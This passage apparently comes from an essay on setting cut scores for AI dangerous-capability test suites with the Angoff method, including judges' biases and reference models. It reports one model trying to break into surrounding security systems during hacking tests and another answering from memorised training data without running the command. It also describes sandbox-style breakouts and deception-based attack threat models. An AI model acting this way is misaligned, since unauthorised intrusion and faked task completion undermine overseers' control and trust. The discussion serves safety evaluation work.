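Teachers remember real people with real marks, but their memories of borderline students are less clear-cut than that implies. Burr and colleagues cite research in which membership of the borderline group varied considerably between areas of knowledge and between clinical skills, and they suggest that doing well on some tasks and badly on others may be what defines a borderline candidate.

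The usual remedy is a detailed scenario with a named actor. In a worked example from Gekker and colleagues, a decision maker worries that AI could enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker then narrows the concern to developers who already work at the site, in one country, over the next year. These insiders can already program and know the organisation, so a model that helps with either adds little danger. Their main obstacle is getting from one machine to others on the network. The model therefore reaches the threshold if its code spreads to other machines and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. The evaluators can test the code against the security products in use at such sites.

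A judge given that description has to invent much less than one asked to imagine "a model that significantly helps attackers". But the description covers only one ability, so if the suite also contains password-cracking tasks, the judge has to guess how a model with a 10% success rate inside a network would do on them. The two SaferAI groups gave very different answers even though they read the same description.

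### Equal danger from different strengths

Two models can be equally dangerous and succeed on different tasks. Real models already differ in which tasks they do well. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi rates the Anthropic model of that name marginally above Anthropic's Mythos 5 on virology, but finds that it can't string together software exploits as Mythos 5 can. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same share of correct answers can also get different ability estimates under item response theory, because some items are more informative about ability than others.

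Judges can avoid averaging over such models if the organisers state the model's abilities. The organisers might describe a model that exploits known flaws in most servers, rarely finds new ones, and loses track of its plan after about four hours. The judges then estimate the chance that this model completes each task. They don't need an opinion on how dangerous it is, so people who disagree about AI risk can work on the same panel.

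The hard part is then deciding which abilities to state. The computer scientist David Duvenaud worked with a team at Anthropic that tried to set thresholds for combinations of skills, such as certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering together. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) says this became "a big mess" and the team felt it couldn't defend the results.

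Three skills with five levels each give 125 combinations. The panel doesn't have to judge them all, because if one combination is dangerous, so is any other that is at least as strong in every skill. Even so, up to 19 combinations can be only just dangerous.

### The same model in other hands

Danger also depends on who uses the model and what defences they face. Gekker and colleagues note that malicious code will probably do no damage in a monitored network if basic security software catches it. When companies upgrade that software, a model has to be more capable to count as borderline.

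They also write that a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks may or may not be dangerous, depending on the threat. A 5% success rate is enough for a criminal who attacks 100 companies, but a saboteur with one chance at one power station will probably fail.

How dangerous a model is also depends on its own conduct. OpenAI considers that severe cyber harm could come from people misusing a model or from a model acting without authorisation. To test for unauthorised action, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra is the better hacker. Sol may therefore be the more dangerous of the two when nobody is misusing them, and a test of ability can't show this.

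The organisers can specify the users, defences and number of attempts in the scenario, and give the cut score an expiry date. Experts can then answer the question, but their answer applies only to that scenario. A regulator who worries about five kinds of attacker needs five cut scores for the same suite, and would have to use the lowest to guard against all five. Unauthorised action needs a separate test.

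### When the test is easier than the attack

Duvenaud gives the example of testing whether a model can mislead people. Misleading people is easy if they trust the model or don't care about the subject, and may be very hard if they are experts. Nobody knows which group is more like the targets of a real attack, or even what the hardest part of an attack would be. He mentions that others have suggested waiting for the right moment to strike or predicting what will look suspicious, neither of which a suite of short tasks would test.

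A test can also be easy by accident. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file. The puzzle had been in its training data, so the model wrote down a command and the correct output without running the command. OpenAI had a similar concern after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Tests can also be harder than real attacks, for example when evaluators cut off internet access for safety.

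The Angoff method can still work when the tasks are too easy. A model capable of the real attack would solve nearly all of them, so judges who recognise this will estimate its chance of solving each task at 90% or 95%, giving a cut score of 36 or 38 out of 40. But if the suite leaves out the hardest part of the attack, a harmless model and a dangerous one might both solve 38 tasks, and no cut score could separate them. The organisers should therefore ask every judge which steps of the scenario have no task in the suite.

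Duvenaud's team tried to calculate how results on small tests relate to real danger. It gathered statistics on single interactions with a model, used them to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year, and worked back to an acceptable score. For example, if a model has 200,000 opportunities for sabotage in a year and the developer accepts a 1% chance that any succeed, the success rate must be below about one in 20 million. But a model that fails all 40 tasks in a test could still have a success rate of 7%. Duvenaud acknowledges that the team's tests are still "toy" in an important sense and don't settle where the thresholds should be.

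### Astra and Opus 5.5 as reference points

Judges can also start from a real model that its developer has classified. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated that conclusion at the model's release two days later.

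Part of the evidence came from the new V8 test, on which Astra did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. A panel on the Critical level can therefore picture one model below the threshold and one above it.

For biological and chemical weapons, the available reference points all fall below the higher threshold. On 22 September Anthropic announced that it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, which concerns known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It relied mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

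These classifications are weak anchors, partly because they don't show how far a model is from the threshold. Suppose Sol solves 12 of 40 tasks and Astra solves 34. Even if OpenAI classified both correctly, the cut score could be anywhere from 13 to 34. A precautionary rating is even less informative. When OpenAI rated Astra as possibly Critical in August, judges could learn only that OpenAI was unsure.

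Judges may also picture the wrong version of the model. OpenAI's results on the V8 test come from a version with special access for security work. A judge who has used only the ordinary version will imagine a model that is weaker at hacking and may set the cut score too low.

The developers also classify their own products, mostly on their own evidence. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and placed it below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", which carries over to Opus 5.5. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 independently, but only for its effect on AI research. METR had access for ten working days, used five tasks and did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

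Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a gradual rise in capability. If each of five successive new models solves two more tasks than the one before, each step is small, but the fifth model solves ten more tasks than the model experts originally examined. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking for particular weaknesses.

The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a revision of the CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. CB-2 used to describe models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now describes models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a moderately resourced team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old description but not the new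 one.

Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to the policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows five versions between February and July 2026. A panel that uses a classified model as a reference point should check which wording the developer applied.

Despite these faults, judges now have something specific to discuss: a model that has already been classified. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 partly because its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor, so a borderline CB-2 model would presumably be better at both. Suppose Opus 5.5 solves 22 of 40 tasks on average and never solves nine of the others because of its poor judgment. If the judges think a borderline model would solve six of those nine on average and do no better elsewhere, the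 cut score is 28.

The experts then estimate nine probabilities instead of 40, and a critic can dispute each one. If Anthropic has misclassified Opus 5.5, the cut score will be wrong, but readers can see which assumption to change.

### How judges' errors would move a threshold on 40 tasks

Without results from such a model, the panel has to estimate every task from scratch, and the judges' usual errors affect the whole total. One of these is the pull towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that when the borderline model's true chance on a task is $p$, the judges write

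$$\text{estimate} = 0.5 + 0.6\,(p-0.5)$$

This pull toward the middle is milder than the one Wyse measured on his exam panels. If the correct cut score for 40 tasks is $C$, the panel sets it at $8 + 0.6C$, which is correct only when $C$ is 20. If the borderline model couldn't solve any of the tasks, the panel would still set the cut score at 8.

Changing the number of allowed attempts can cause larger errors. In each of the last two rows of the table, either the judges or the developer counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The figures are based on the assumptions that attempts are independent and that every borderline model has the same 20% chance of success per attempt.

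| Case | Borderline model's average score | Panel's cut score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, average chance 20% | 8 | 12.8 |
| Easy tasks, average chance 80% | 32 | 27.2 |
| Hard tasks, judges assume one attempt, developer allows three | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Hard tasks, judges assume three attempts, developer allows one | 8 | 19.7 |

On the hard tasks, a model can score 12, well above the borderline model's average of 8, without being flagged. If the borderline model has a 20% chance of success on every task, it reaches the correct cut score of 8 in 56% of single runs, but reaches the 13 now required in only 4%. The error of 4.8 marks is three times the standard error of 1.6 estimated earlier for a panel of ten.

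On the easy tasks, the error causes false alarms. A model with a 75% chance of success on each task is slightly below the borderline, but the panel's cut score flags it in 82% of runs, compared with 30% for the correct cut score.

If the developer allows more attempts than the judges assumed, harmless models get flagged too. A model with only a 12% chance of success per attempt would typically reach the cut score of 12.8. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous: if the judges assume three attempts and the developer allows one, a model needs about a 49% chance of success on each task to reach the threshold, more than twice the borderline model's 20%.

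The organisers could correct the estimates by moving them away from 50%, as Bramley describes. This would bring 12.8 marks back down to 8 if the judges' estimates really are pulled towards 50%, but it would also magnify the panel's other errors, raising a standard error of 1.6 marks to 2.7. The organisers would first have to measure the pull using the same kind of judges and tasks.

### A test with hidden results

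A developer could measure these errors now by having a panel rate a real model before it rates the imagined one:

1. The developer runs an existing model ten times on each of the 40 tasks, with a fixed scaffold and attempt budget, and keeps the results secret.
2. The judges learn which model it is, read its documentation and see the tasks. Each judge estimates its chance of success on every task, first alone and then again after a discussion.
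3. The organisers compare both sets of estimates with the results and write down any correction they intend to make.
4. The judges rate the borderline model under the same conditions. They see the real model's results only afterwards, so they can't copy them.

Ten runs would measure the real model's average score with a standard error of at most one mark. The organisers should look at single tasks as well as the total, because different errors can produce the same total. If the model averages 10 marks and the judges' estimates add up to 14, the judges may have pulled every estimate towards 50%, as in the formula, or they may have been 10 percentage points too high on every task.

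These errors need different corrections. If the judges' estimates for the borderline model add up to 20, correcting for the pull leaves the cut score at 20, while correcting for general optimism lowers it to 16. Comparing the estimates with real success rates on individual tasks shows which error occurred. If two tasks' real success rates differ by 50 points, their estimates differ by only 30 points under the pull but by the full 50 under general optimism.

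The judges should also have to beat a simple forecast, such as an older model's success rate on each task. Judges who can't beat that forecast for a model they have used give us little reason to trust their estimates for a hypothetical one. If they can, the test would also provide the missing comparison between specialists and a statistical formula, because the formula could forecast the same hidden results.

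Judges who do well on a real model could still do much worse on the borderline one, because they may have used the real model for months but know the borderline model only from a description. To make the two tasks more alike, the organisers could hide the real model's name and give the judges a description of its abilities no longer than the one for the borderline model. The organisers could then check how well the judges picture a model from a description alone.

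Even this version would somewhat overstate how well the judges can picture a borderline model, because it describes a real system. The borderline model's description has to be invented, and it may combine abilities that no real model would have together. Success with one generation of models may also not carry over to the next if the new models have different strengths. And the hidden results can't show whether a model that fits the borderline description would enable the attack, or whether the 40 tasks include the attack's hardest step.
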